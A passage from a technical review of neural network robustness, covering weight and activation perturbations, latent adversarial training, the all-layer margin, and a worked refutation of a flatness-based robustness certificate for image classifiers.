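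They also identified the activation side of the pairing. The top eigenvector of the average $h_ih_i^\top$ nearly coincided with the mean activation, with a squared cosine of 0.997 on average and never below 0.964. This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, so activations from different examples share a large common component. The sharpest weight directions of such a layer therefore act much like changes to its biases, pushing the pre-activations of most examples in the same direction. The pattern was weaker in the early layers of deeper networks and in networks with batch normalization, which centers the values passed between layers, removing the common component.

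### A test of alignment

One can measure directly how much a shared weight direction has in common with the harmful direction of a particular example. Let $V$ be a weight direction with Frobenius norm 1 and let $u$ be a pre-activation direction of length 1, for instance $g/\|g\|$. Then compute

$$s=\frac{u^{\top}V\,h}{\|h\|}$$

This score is the cosine between $V$ and $uh^\top/\|h\|$, the weight direction that most efficiently moves this example along $u$. It lies between $-1$ and $1$ and equals $1$ only if the two weight directions are identical. It is also the product of two quantities worth reporting separately. The first is how far $V$ moves the pre-activation relative to the length of $h$, and the second is the cosine between that movement and $u$.

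The table applies the test to the weight direction from the worked example, rescaled to norm 1.

| Activation $h$ | Harmful direction $u$ | Movement relative to $\lVert h\rVert$ | Cosine with $u$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (5, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | any | 0 | undefined | 0 |

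The third and fourth rows have the same score for different reasons. In the third, the weight change has its full effect on the pre-activation but pushes it partly in the wrong direction. In the fourth, it pushes in the right direction, but the activation only partly overlaps with the one that $V$ targets.

Interpreting a score from a real layer requires two reference values, the spread expected by chance and the highest average a shared direction can reach. For a random $V$ in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, scores have mean zero and standard deviation 0.001, so even 0.05 would be far above chance. The highest possible average is the norm of the mean of the matrices $u_ih_i^\top/\|h_i\|$, which is usually below 1. For 100 examples with perpendicular activations, it is only 0.1. An average near this maximum would mean that the weight direction is almost as well aligned as any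 shared direction could be.

Suppose $V$ is the average weight gradient rescaled to norm 1 and each $u_i$ is the gradient direction of example $i$. Then the average score, with each example weighted by $\|g_i\|\|h_i\|$, equals the norm of the average gradient divided by the average norm of the individual gradients. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the natural choice for $V$ is instead the top eigenvector of the layer's Hessian block. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so one has to fix the sign of $V$ once for the whole dataset. Choosing it separately for each example would hide the cancellation that the test is meant to detect.

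No published measurement of exactly this score has turned up, though one may exist under another name. Dherin and colleagues computed a score similar in form, the cosine between the weight change converted from prompt examples and the weight change from training on the same examples, and found the two highly aligned. But their activation change comes from helpful examples and lowers the loss, so the result is little evidence about harmful directions.

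The eigenvector comparisons of Wu and colleagues are closer in substance. For a weight eigenvector $V$ they computed $\|V\bar v\|^2$ and $\|V^\top\bar u\|^2$, which measure how much of $V$ lies along the dominant activation direction and along a given eigenvector of the average $G_i$. In the first fully connected layer of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, the leading weight eigenvectors all strongly matched the dominant activation direction, and each matched mainly one eigenvector of the average $G_i$. These comparisons use averages, so they don't show whether the examples' own worst directions $u_i$ agree with one another. For examples whose activations lie close to the mean, the movement factor in the score should be near 1, so the score would depend almost entirely on that agreement.

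## Perturbing every hidden layer at once

The conversion between activation changes and weight changes works one layer at a time, but a deep network that is robust at one layer may not be robust at the next. Experiments on image classifiers in 2019 showed this for the input, the most heavily defended layer.

### Robust at the input, fragile inside

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) took classifiers that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images perturbed to raise the loss. They ran PGD on the activations of a hidden layer, leaving the image unchanged. To set the budget, they attacked each test image in the usual way and recorded the largest change in any entry of the layer's activation. They made the budget proportional to the average of these changes.

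They used five datasets: the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, the house numbers of SVHN, and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. On all of them, the classifiers made more errors under the hidden attack than under the input attack. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. (Kumari and colleagues plotted these accuracies as curves and gave no exact figures.)

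A network can resist input attacks because its early layers damp small perturbations, even if its later layers would amplify them. Training on perturbed images does little to make the later layers less sensitive, because the perturbations that the early layers suppress rarely reach the later ones.

The budget probably exaggerates the weakness, though. If it is about as large as the typical shift from an input attack, it also allows shifts of that size in every other direction, including many that no image could produce. Kumari and colleagues also tried to exploit the weakness by finding a harmful hidden activation and then searching for an image that produces it. On CIFAR-10 this attack left accuracy at 47.46 percent, against 47.41 percent for 10-step PGD. It was slightly stronger than PGD on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. So an attacker who controls only the image seems to have been unable to exploit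 most of the hidden weakness.

Training against the hidden attack still made the classifier more robust to input attacks. Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes the classifier for a few passes through the data on a weighted sum of two losses, one under an input attack and one under a hidden attack. The table gives percent accuracy under input attacks after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Input attacks only | Plus random hidden noise | Plus hidden attacks (LAT) |
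|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12 | 46.99 | 53.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72 | 22.44 | 27.03 |
| SVHN | 54.58 | 54.69 | 60.23 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52 | 18.81 | 22.00 |
| MNIST | 93.75 | 93.59 | 94.21 |

Random noise did almost nothing, so the gain depends on choosing a harmful direction. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, except on Restricted ImageNet, where it fell by two points. The LAT figures come from the best-performing layer for each dataset, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. But picking one of four layers at random at each step still gave 53.50 percent on CIFAR-10.

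Taking only one gradient step in the hidden layer gave just 48.83 percent. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, made single steps work by perturbing the input and two early hidden layers together, from the start of training. Single-step training on inputs alone is fast but prone to sudden collapse, in which the network keeps resisting single-step attacks and loses all resistance to longer ones. Their method moves every entry of activation $h_k$ by $\eta_k$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. To first order, the loss after perturbation is

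$$\ell+\sum_k \eta_k\,\|\nabla_{h_k}\ell\|_1$$

because multiplying a gradient by its own signs gives the sum of its absolute values. Training on the perturbed loss therefore also shrinks the gradients at those layers, although nobody added a penalty for them. This is the method's implicit regularizer. Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients go with a loss that is closer to linear, so that a single step lands nearer the true worst case. Their argument replaces the Hessian with the outer product of the gradient with itself, which is a crude approximation.

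On CIFAR-10, Park and Lee's networks kept 47.06 percent accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts, while networks trained with single-step perturbations of the inputs alone kept 0.01 percent. Seven-step PGD training reached 51.63 percent but took 383 minutes, compared with 105 for Park and Lee's method. Their result depended heavily on the choice of layers, and robust accuracy fell to zero when they moved the hidden perturbations to two later layers.

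AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, lowered the figures for their method and for PGD training to 44.62 and 48.65 percent. The 2019 results were measured with PGD and a few attacks that do not use the model's gradients, so they may also be a few points too high. Casper and colleagues, among others, have since applied latent adversarial training to language models.

### The smallest perturbation across all layers

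A perturbation confined to one hidden layer misses errors that build up from small changes in several. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, therefore perturb every layer together. Write the network as a composition of layers $f_1,\dots,f_k$, with $h_0=x$, and let

$$h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|$$

Each layer acts on an activation that the earlier perturbations have already changed, and its own perturbation $\delta_i$ is scaled by the length of that activation. The all-layer margin is the smallest joint perturbation that makes the final output wrong:

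$$m_F(x,y)=\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^k\|\delta_i\|^2}\quad\text{such that the perturbed network misclassifies }x$$

If the network already misclassifies $x$, the margin is zero. For a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1, this margin reduces to the ordinary output margin, the distance between the score and the decision threshold.

The scaling factor looks like a technicality, but it ties the margin to the weights. Suppose the perturbations apply only to the outputs of weight matrices, before the nonlinearity, as in Wei and Ma's bounds for neural networks. By the rank-one identity, the smallest weight change with the same effect as $\delta_i$ then has Frobenius norm exactly $\|\delta_i\|$. Applying this layer by layer gives

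$$m_F(x,y)=\min_{V_1,\dots,V_k}\sqrt{\sum_i\|V_i\|_F^2}\quad\text{such that the network with weights }W_i+V_i\text{ misclassifies }x$$

For a single input, the smallest harmful change to the hidden layers is the same size as the smallest harmful change to the weights. This holds for networks of any depth and changes of any size. Without the scaling, the two sizes would differ by a factor of $\|h_{i-1}\|$ at each layer.

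Wei and Ma remark that their margin can be seen as a notion of sharpness, and Ma (2022), in *Lecture Notes for Machine Learning Theory (CS229M/STATS214)*, links it to SAM through the weight gradient of a single example. The equality above is stronger than either remark, but it does not always hold. The lecture notes add each perturbation after the nonlinearity, where it can have effects that no weight change can, such as making a ReLU's output negative, so that version of the margin can be smaller than the smallest harmful weight change. The equality also fails for convolutional layers, because they apply the same weights at every position in an image, while an activation perturbation can vary across positions.

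In the two-weight network, suppose both weights and the input are 1, and the prediction is correct while the output stays above 0.5. Perturbing one layer alone takes a change of 0.5 to bring the output down to 0.5. Lowering both weights to about 0.71 has the same effect but takes a change of only 0.29 in each layer, for a joint size of 0.41, which is the all-layer margin.

The rescaled network with weights 3 and 1/3 computes the same function, yet its margin is only 0.17, because a small change to the second weight now has most of the effect. Dinh and colleagues' objection to raw sharpness therefore applies here too, even with perturbations scaled by the activation's length. Wei and Ma's general definition gives each layer's perturbation its own weighting factor, and in this example, measuring each perturbation relative to the weight it acts on brings the margin back to 0.41.

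### Why the layer complexities add

Wei and Ma designed the margin to explain generalization. For linear classifiers, a large output margin relative to the size of the weights guarantees low test error. For deep networks, the same approach gives poor guarantees because a small change in an early layer can grow at every later layer.

Their bound covers all networks of a given design that classify every one of the $n$ training examples correctly. With high probability over the choice of training data,

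$$\text{test error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\ \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{1}{m_F(x_j,y_j)^2}}\ \log^2 n\ +\ \zeta$$

Here $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$, or how many meaningfully different functions the layer could compute. For a weight matrix, it grows with the size of the weights. $\zeta$ is small and shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant. The test error is therefore low if the layers are simple and the training examples have large all-layer margins. The margins enter as inverse squares, so a few very fragile examples can dominate the average.

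To see why the complexities add instead of multiplying, replace every layer $f_i$ with a slightly different layer $\hat f_i$. Take the perturbation that just broke the old network. At each layer, add a correction equal to the difference between the old and new layers' outputs, divided by $\|h_{i-1}\|$. The new network then passes through exactly the same activations as the old one and makes the same error. Each correction is no larger than the distance between the two layers, meaning the largest difference in their outputs per unit of input length. The margins of the two networks can therefore differ by at most

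$$|m_F-m_{\hat F}|\le\sqrt{\sum_i\|f_i-\hat f_i\|^2}$$

No product over layers appears, because each correction cancels a discrepancy before the next layer can amplify it. The scaling is essential here too, because without it the correction at each layer would grow with the length of the incoming activation, which each earlier layer can multiply.

The remaining step is to count the combinations of layers needed to approximate every possible network. An entry from a finite list approximates each layer. The number of combinations is the product of the lists' lengths, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If the lists are finer for some layers than for others in the right proportion, this sum grows as $(\sum_iC_i)^2$. The bound contains its square root, which grows as the sum of the complexities.

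Ten layers that can each double the length of a vector can together amplify it by a factor of 1,024, while the sum of their ten factors is 20. The gap between these numbers overstates the improvement, because a network that really amplifies perturbations a thousandfold also has tiny all-layer margins. Ma shows informally that in the worst case, $1/m_F$ is about as large as the product of the layers' norms divided by the output margin. The bound improves on older ones when networks amplify perturbations around real examples much less than their weight norms allow.

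To first order, the output margin $\gamma$ gives an estimate of how large $m_F$ must be:

$$m_F\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\|h_{i-1}\|\,\|J_i\|\big)^2}}$$

$J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the pre-activation of layer $i$, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The factor $\|h_{i-1}\|$ converts a change in the weights into a change in the pre-activation, and $\|J_i\|$ converts that into a change in the output. Wei and Ma make a version of this rigorous for smooth nonlinearities by adding terms for how quickly the derivatives change. ReLU has a kink at zero, so their bound for ReLU networks has to use the margin itself.

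### Training for a larger margin

Wei and Ma also turned the margin into a training method, all-layer margin optimization (AMO). Instead of searching for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, AMO looks for one that raises the loss a lot relative to its size, by maximizing $\ell(F(x,\delta),y)-\lambda\|\delta\|^2$. For each batch of examples, the procedure is:

1. Give every example its own perturbation vector at every chosen layer, starting from zero.
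2. Run the examples through the network, adding $\|h_j\|\delta_j$ after layer $j$, and compute the loss.
3. Update the perturbations by $\delta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell$, which climbs the loss while shrinking $\delta$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of $t$ times.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, run the batch again, and update the weights to lower the perturbed loss.

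Wei and Ma used $t=1$ and $\eta=0.01$. With $t=1$, the shrinking in step 3 has no effect because the perturbations start at zero, so AMO becomes a single gradient step at every layer. Unlike SAM, it does not rescale that step to a fixed length, so examples with small gradients receive small perturbations. Larger values of $t$ made little difference.

Step 2 also departs from the theory by scaling each perturbation by the layer's output instead of its input. In the two-weight network, this makes each perturbation a percentage change and gives all the rescaled versions the same margin. But the size of $\delta_j$ no longer equals the size of the matching weight change.

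Wei and Ma tested AMO on WideResNets, which are convolutional image classifiers with many channels per layer. The table gives error rates in percent for the larger of their two networks, WRN28-10.

| Dataset | Setting | Standard training | AMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Usual training | 3.82 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | No data augmentation | 8.28 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% random labels | 8.17 | 6.01 |
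| CIFAR-100 | Usual training | 18.85 | 17.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | No data augmentation | 30.04 | 24.67 |

These are the best validation errors reached at any point in a single training run. Picking the best point makes both columns look better than they should, and a single run cannot show how much the results vary by chance. The consistent results are more persuasive than any one entry, since AMO also had the lower error in all five comparisons on the smaller WRN16-10 and in one on VGG-19, an older design. AMO also beat dropout, which randomly switches off hidden neurons during training. Tuned dropout reached 3.52 percent error on CIFAR-10 with WRN28-10. This suggests that perturbing in the harmful direction matters, though dropout differs from AMO in more than its randomness.

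Wei and Ma also combined AMO with adversarial training, updating the hidden perturbations alongside the PGD steps on the image. They tested the networks with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack fell from 45.47 to 42.38 percent for WRN28-10. That drop may not be due entirely to AMO, because Wei and Ma also halved the batch size to fit the hidden perturbations in memory and changed the learning rate and weight decay. On WRN16-10 they kept all three settings the same, and the error still fell from 48.75 to 45.94 percent.

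Lower error is only indirect evidence that the margins grew. Wei and Ma call the margin "likely difficult to compute exactly", and a gradient search gives only an upper bound. If the search finds a perturbation that causes an error, the margin can be no larger than that perturbation, but the search may miss smaller ones. Training could also raise the measured margin by making the search less effective, without making the network more robust. Ruling out smaller perturbations that cause errors requires a proof. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), for example, proves a bound on how far the gap between two class scores can move when the weights of every layer change.

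### One example or all of them

The all-layer margin is defined for a single example, while the usual weight test applies the same weight change to all examples. Where the equality with weight changes holds, any shared weight change smaller than the smallest margin in the dataset leaves every correct prediction intact, and some change of exactly that size causes at least one error.

But the margins don't show how many examples a single weight change can break. If 100 examples each have a margin of 0.1 at a single layer, a weight change of size 0.1 breaks them all when they share an activation and a harmful direction, but it takes a change of size 1 when their activations are perpendicular.

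Training can avoid the sharing by giving each example its own weight change, as in $m$-sharpness with $m=1$. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) points out that this requires a separate copy of the model for every example. AMO needs only one vector per layer for each example, so in fully connected networks hidden perturbations achieve nearly the same effect with far fewer resources.

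Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, studied the version of SAM that perturbs the weights separately for each example. When 30 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, its best test accuracy was 17 percent higher than that of ordinary training. To find out why, they split each example's gradient into two factors, how wrong the output is and how the output depends on the weights. Applying the perturbation only to the second factor kept nearly all of the benefit. They showed that in a two-layer linear network, perturbing only this factor acts approximately like a penalty on the length of the hidden activation and the size of the last layer's weights. Adding such a penalty directly to deep networks recovered a substantial part of the gain.

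The penalty fits the theory of the all-layer margin, since a given weight change moves the pre-activation less when the activation has a smaller norm. But with wrong labels, test accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls as the network memorizes the errors. Baek and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to the path that training takes rather than the flatness of the solution it reaches. AMO's improvement with random labels, from 8.17 to 6.01 percent, is also measured at the best point in a run, so it may have the same cause. If it does, it is weak evidence that the fully trained network has larger margins.

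## Using weight flatness to certify robustness

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated radius raises the loss by more than a stated tolerance. The exact conversion between activation changes and weight changes suggests a way to derive one from weight flatness. If a small input change moves the last activation only slightly, and that movement has the same effect as a slight weight change, then a loss that is flat in the weights should stay nearly constant around the input.

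*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, turned this idea into a theorem and reported experiments on image classifiers. In September 2026, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) refuted the theorem with three training examples and proved a different bound in its place.

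### A flatness score for one layer

The theorem builds on relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues define for a single layer. With $w_s$ for row $s$ of the weight matrix $W$, and $H_{s,s'}$ for the part of the Hessian that pairs the weights of rows $s$ and $s'$, it is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}(w_s\cdot w_{s'})\ \mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

A low $\kappa$ means a flat loss, despite the name. Because $\kappa$ multiplies curvature by the size of the weights, rescaling whole layers does not change it. For the second weight of the two-weight network, $\kappa=(w_2h)^2$, which is 1 in all three rescaled versions. Petzka and colleagues measured $\kappa$ at 110 minima of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 and found that it correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than the plain Hessian trace or the weight norm did.

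They also proved that, at a minimum of the training loss, moving each activation by a fraction $t$ of its length in a random direction raises the average loss by about $t^2\kappa/2m$, where $m$ is the number of entries in the activation. This average is not enough to certify robustness, because a certificate has to cover the worst direction for each example.

Walter and colleagues use a simpler score, $\hat\kappa=\|W\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, which is never smaller than $\kappa$. They call it relative sharpness. In the last layer of a classifier, softmax turns the scores $Wh$ into probabilities $p$, and the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. The Hessian with respect to the scores is then $G=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Combined with the Kronecker formula for a layer's Hessian, this gives a closed form for one example:

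$$\hat\kappa=\|W\|_F^2\ \|h\|^2\ \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

The sum is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the model's predicted probabilities differ. It is 0.5 when the model splits all the probability equally between two classes, and it approaches zero as the probability of one class approaches 1. Computing the score takes one pass over the probabilities and the activation, without building the Hessian.

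Walter and colleagues argue that measuring flatness at the last layer is enough. In a ReLU network, the Hessian block of each earlier layer is $G$ carried backward through the weights, so if $G$ is zero, these blocks are zero too. They also conclude that Hessian-based sharpness is highest in the last layer. This does not follow, because the weights in between can amplify the curvature. Their own sharpness estimates for a WideResNet were in the tens at the last layer and around a thousand four layers earlier. The estimates did rise and fall in the same way at all five layers during an attack, which is better support for measuring only the last.

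### From flat weights to a safe radius

The argument for the certificate has six steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest allowed change to the input, in Euclidean length, and $\tau$ the largest acceptable rise in the loss.

1. Suppose the layers before the last can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $c$, their Lipschitz constant. The input change then moves the activation $h$ by at most $c\varepsilon$.
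2. Suppose also that every activation has length at least $r$. The new activation equals $h+tAh$, where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix that turns $h$ toward the direction of movement, and $t\le c\varepsilon/r$.
3. By the multiplicative identity of Petzka and colleagues, this has the same effect as keeping $h$ and changing the weights to $W+tWA$.
4. A Taylor expansion in the weights bounds the rise in the loss by $t\,\|W\|_F\|\nabla_W\ell\|_F+\tfrac12t^2\hat\kappa$ plus a remainder.
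5. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the first term drops out. With a bound on the third derivatives for the remainder, $k$ classes and $m$ activation entries, this leaves

$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)\ \le\ \frac{c^2\varepsilon^2}{2r^2}\,\hat\kappa+\frac{km\,c^6\varepsilon^3}{24\,r^3}$$

6. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\tau$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the certified radius.

When the quadratic term dominates, the radius is about $(r/c)\sqrt{2\tau/\hat\kappa}$, so flatter examples get larger radii. (The 2025 preprint gives a cube root instead, because of an error in solving the cubic equation.) As $\hat\kappa$ goes to zero, the cubic term keeps the radius from growing without limit. Walter and colleagues intended the bound to establish that flatness brings some robustness near each example, not to be tight enough for practical use.

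### Scaling the last layer

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor $s$ between 0.25 and 50. This multiplies every class score by $s$, so the highest score stays the highest and no predicted class changes, as with the rescaled scores that Andriushchenko and colleagues examined.

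Scaling does change the model's confidence. In a two-class problem, a lead of 2 points gives the correct class a probability of 88 percent. With $s=10$, the lead becomes 20 points and the other class has a probability of about two in a billion. The uncertainty term shrinks exponentially while $\|W\|_F^2$ grows only as $s^2$, so the relative sharpness eventually falls toward zero.

Walter and colleagues attacked the original ResNet-18 with 25 tiny PGD steps and then measured the loss along the same paths in the scaled versions. The more they scaled up the last layer, the less the loss rose. With $s=50$, the loss along an example path stayed almost constant at first and then rose abruptly. They call the flat stretch a basin. Images with lower sharpness at the start had wider basins, a correlation that was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100.

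Scaling does not move any image farther from a wrong answer, so the basins are not evidence that flatness protects the network. For large $s$, the loss is close to zero while the correct class leads, and close to $s$ times the correct class's deficit once another class overtakes it. On a path that crosses the decision boundary, the loss therefore starts to rise at the boundary, which scaling leaves in place. Initial sharpness probably predicts the width of the basin because images far from the boundary tend to get confident predictions.

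A stronger attack on ResNet-18, with 10 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 per pixel, reduced accuracy to 0 percent at $s=1$ but left it at 93 percent at $s=100$, as high as on clean images. The 93 percent is misleading, because the scaled networks predict the same classes as the original and so were also fooled by every adversarial image found at $s=1$. The attack failed at $s=100$ only because the loss was too flat for its gradients to guide the search, a problem known as gradient masking.

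Adversarial training can be used to test the reverse, whether a more robust network is also flatter. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had basins about 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary one, but its Hessian trace was higher, at 1.0 against 0.6, so choosing the network with the lower curvature would have meant choosing the less robust one. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to lower confidence.

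### Flat regions of confident error

The correct label does not appear in the closed form for $\hat\kappa$, so a confident wrong answer gets the same score as an equally confident right one. The table shows how a two-class example changes as an attack reduces the correct class's lead. The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that lead shrinks.

| Lead of the correct class | Its probability | Uncertainty term | Loss | Slope |
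|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.210 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 6.002 | 0.998 |

The uncertainty term peaks where the classes tie and is small on both sides. An earlier paper, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), reported this pattern in real classifiers. During a 10-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, relative sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell close to zero in all four architectures, while the loss kept climbing. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in a fairly sharp region, but the attack still ended in a flat one.

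The name "uncanny valley" refers to the flat region on the wrong side of the boundary. The later paper describes gradients there as nearly vanishing, which is true only for the loss with respect to the class that the model now predicts. With respect to the correct label, the loss is steep and almost linear, as the last row of the table shows. Its curvature is therefore close to zero, but a small weight change can still raise the loss a lot. As a result, a region counts as flat under a Hessian-based score even when the loss there fails the weight test that defines flatness.

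Adversarial training pushed the flat region farther from the original image. WideResNets trained against larger budgets reached it later in the attack, and those trained with budgets above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions. The drop in sharpness was also less pronounced in three language models attacked through their prompts. Walter and colleagues suggest that these attacks are weaker because an attacker can change text only one whole token at a time.

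If attacks end in unusually flat regions, low sharpness might be used to detect them. In a preliminary test on one WideResNet, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with 92 percent accuracy. But an attacker who knew the threshold could stop at a point with ordinary sharpness, and Walter and colleagues did not test this attack.

### A slope hidden by the average

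The fifth step of the proof is wrong. The average gradient can be zero while the gradients of single examples are not, as in the two-weight network, but the certificate is supposed to hold for each example. Opazo constructed a case simple enough to check by hand.

All three training examples have the input 1, which is also the activation. Two are labeled class 1 and the third is labeled class 0. The last layer has one weight per class, 0 for class 0 and $\log 2\approx0.693$ for class 1, which gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. This matches the share of class-1 labels, so it minimizes the average loss. If class 1's score rises slightly relative to class 0's, the loss falls at a rate of 1/3 for each of the two class-1 examples and rises at a rate of 2/3 for the other. The three slopes are nonzero but sum to zero.

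Now move one of the class-1 examples from 1 to 0.99. The lead of class 1 shrinks by 0.00693, and the loss rises by 0.00232. Nearly all of this comes from the slope, since a third of 0.00693 is 0.00231. The relative sharpness is

$$\hat\kappa=(\log 2)^2\times1\times\tfrac49\approx0.214$$

With $c=1$, $r=0.99$, $k=2$ and $m=1$, the bound on the rise is only 0.000011, but the actual rise is more than 210 times as large. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certified radius is 0.0299. This move of 0.01 is within that radius, yet it produces a rise 23 times the tolerance. Keeping the gradient term from the fourth step would have added about 0.0033 to the bound, enough to cover the rise.

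Identical inputs with conflicting labels are unusual, but the certificate would fail even if labels were consistent. With finite weights, softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so no example with a nonzero activation has a gradient of exactly zero. A gradient near zero is not enough either, because the curvature shrinks with it. In the two-class case, the slope is $1-p_y$ and the curvature is $p_y(1-p_y)$, so both approach zero as the model grows confident in the right answer. The slope still contributes more than the curvature to the change in loss whenever the correct class's logit lead changes by less than 2.

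Opazo then measured the omitted slope term in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images per network, or 10,240 network-image pairs. For each pair, Opazo moved the last activation along its loss gradient by a fraction of the activation's length. The loss rose by more than the quadratic term in every pair at fractions up to 0.003, and in 98 percent of pairs at 0.01. The slope term was typically about 1,060 times as large as the quadratic term at a fraction of 0.00001, 10.6 times as large at 0.001, and about equal to it at 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.1, the radius computed from curvature alone allowed the loss to rise by more than the tolerance in 24 percent of the pairs.

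These measurements compare the loss with the quadratic term only. The full bound also includes the cubic term, which grows with the sixth power of $c$ and could be large enough to bound the loss at larger perturbations in a deep network. It can't be at small perturbations, where the loss's linear term exceeds any combination of quadratic and cubic terms. The measurements also used test images, while the theorem is about the training set. Both the gradients and the curvature are probably smaller on training images.

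The bound on the cubic term also has a gap, which Opazo does not discuss. In the third step, the weights move by up to $t\|W\|_F$, but Walter and colleagues bound the cubic term as though the weights moved by at most $t$. Their bound therefore lacks a factor of $\|W\|_F^3$, which matters most when someone has scaled up the last layer.

Even the version of the bound that keeps the gradient term can fail. One counterexample is a two-class network whose activation is its two-number input, with the weight row $(1000,0)$ for the correct class and $(0,0)$ for the other. At the input $(0.1,0.99)$, the correct class leads by 100 points, so the slope and curvature of the loss are both practically zero. Lowering the first number by 0.2 puts the wrong class 100 points ahead and raises the loss from nearly 0 to 100, but with $r=0.9$ the bound allows a rise of less than 0.002.

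### Same predictions, different scores

The score also depends on how one writes down the classifier. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of $W$ adds $v\cdot h$ to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But the shift changes $\|W\|_F^2$, and with it the relative sharpness, which can grow without limit. In the three-example network, adding 10 to both weights raises $\hat\kappa$ from 0.214 to about 95 and shrinks the certified radius from 0.0299 to 0.0014, although every prediction stays the same. (The smaller radius is still false.)

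Relative flatness in its original form does not have this problem. For the last layer, $\kappa$ equals $\|h\|^2$ times the variance of a row of $W$ picked at random with probabilities $p$, and shifting every row equally does not change the variance. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), which adapts relative flatness to convolutional networks, also avoids the problem because it keeps the products between rows. Opazo corrects for the problem by subtracting the mean row from every row before computing $\hat\kappa$, which gives the lowest value any shift can reach.

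This fault makes the radius arbitrary, but it would not alone make a certificate false, because every shifted version of $\hat\kappa$ is still at least as large as $\kappa$. The effect is small in ordinary training. The five ResNets began with scores 10 to 12 percent above the centered value, and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, gradually removed the difference. But fixing one class's row at zero, another standard convention, doubles the score on average. Centering does not make the score accurate, either. In small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock, the centered score was more than 100 times $\kappa$.

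The score's dependence on row shifts is a bigger problem when the score is part of a training objective. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data well before it generalizes. They trained networks to avoid flat solutions and found that these networks generalized late, which they took as evidence that relative flatness may be necessary for generalization. Opazo points out that such training can raise the score by lengthening the mean row, without changing the network's predictions.

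To test how much this matters, Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions, shifting the rows of one network in each pair until its score was 100 times as high. After a single training step with the raw score in the objective, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, the largest difference in a class probability was at least 0.99. With the centered score, the predictions in each pair still matched to within rounding error. Ordinary training produces far smaller shifts than the ones Opazo used. Opazo's longer runs did not settle whether flatness is necessary for generalization.

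### A radius that holds

Opazo's replacement bound keeps the slope and limits the curvature everywhere instead of measuring it at one point. Let $g_h=W^\top(p-e_y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two rows of $W$. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the curvature of the loss is the variance of $u\cdot w_j$ when class $j$ is drawn from the model's probabilities. These values span a range of at most $D$, and a quantity with that range has a variance of at most $D^2/4$. Every activation change $d$ therefore satisfies

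$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\ \le\ \|g_h\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

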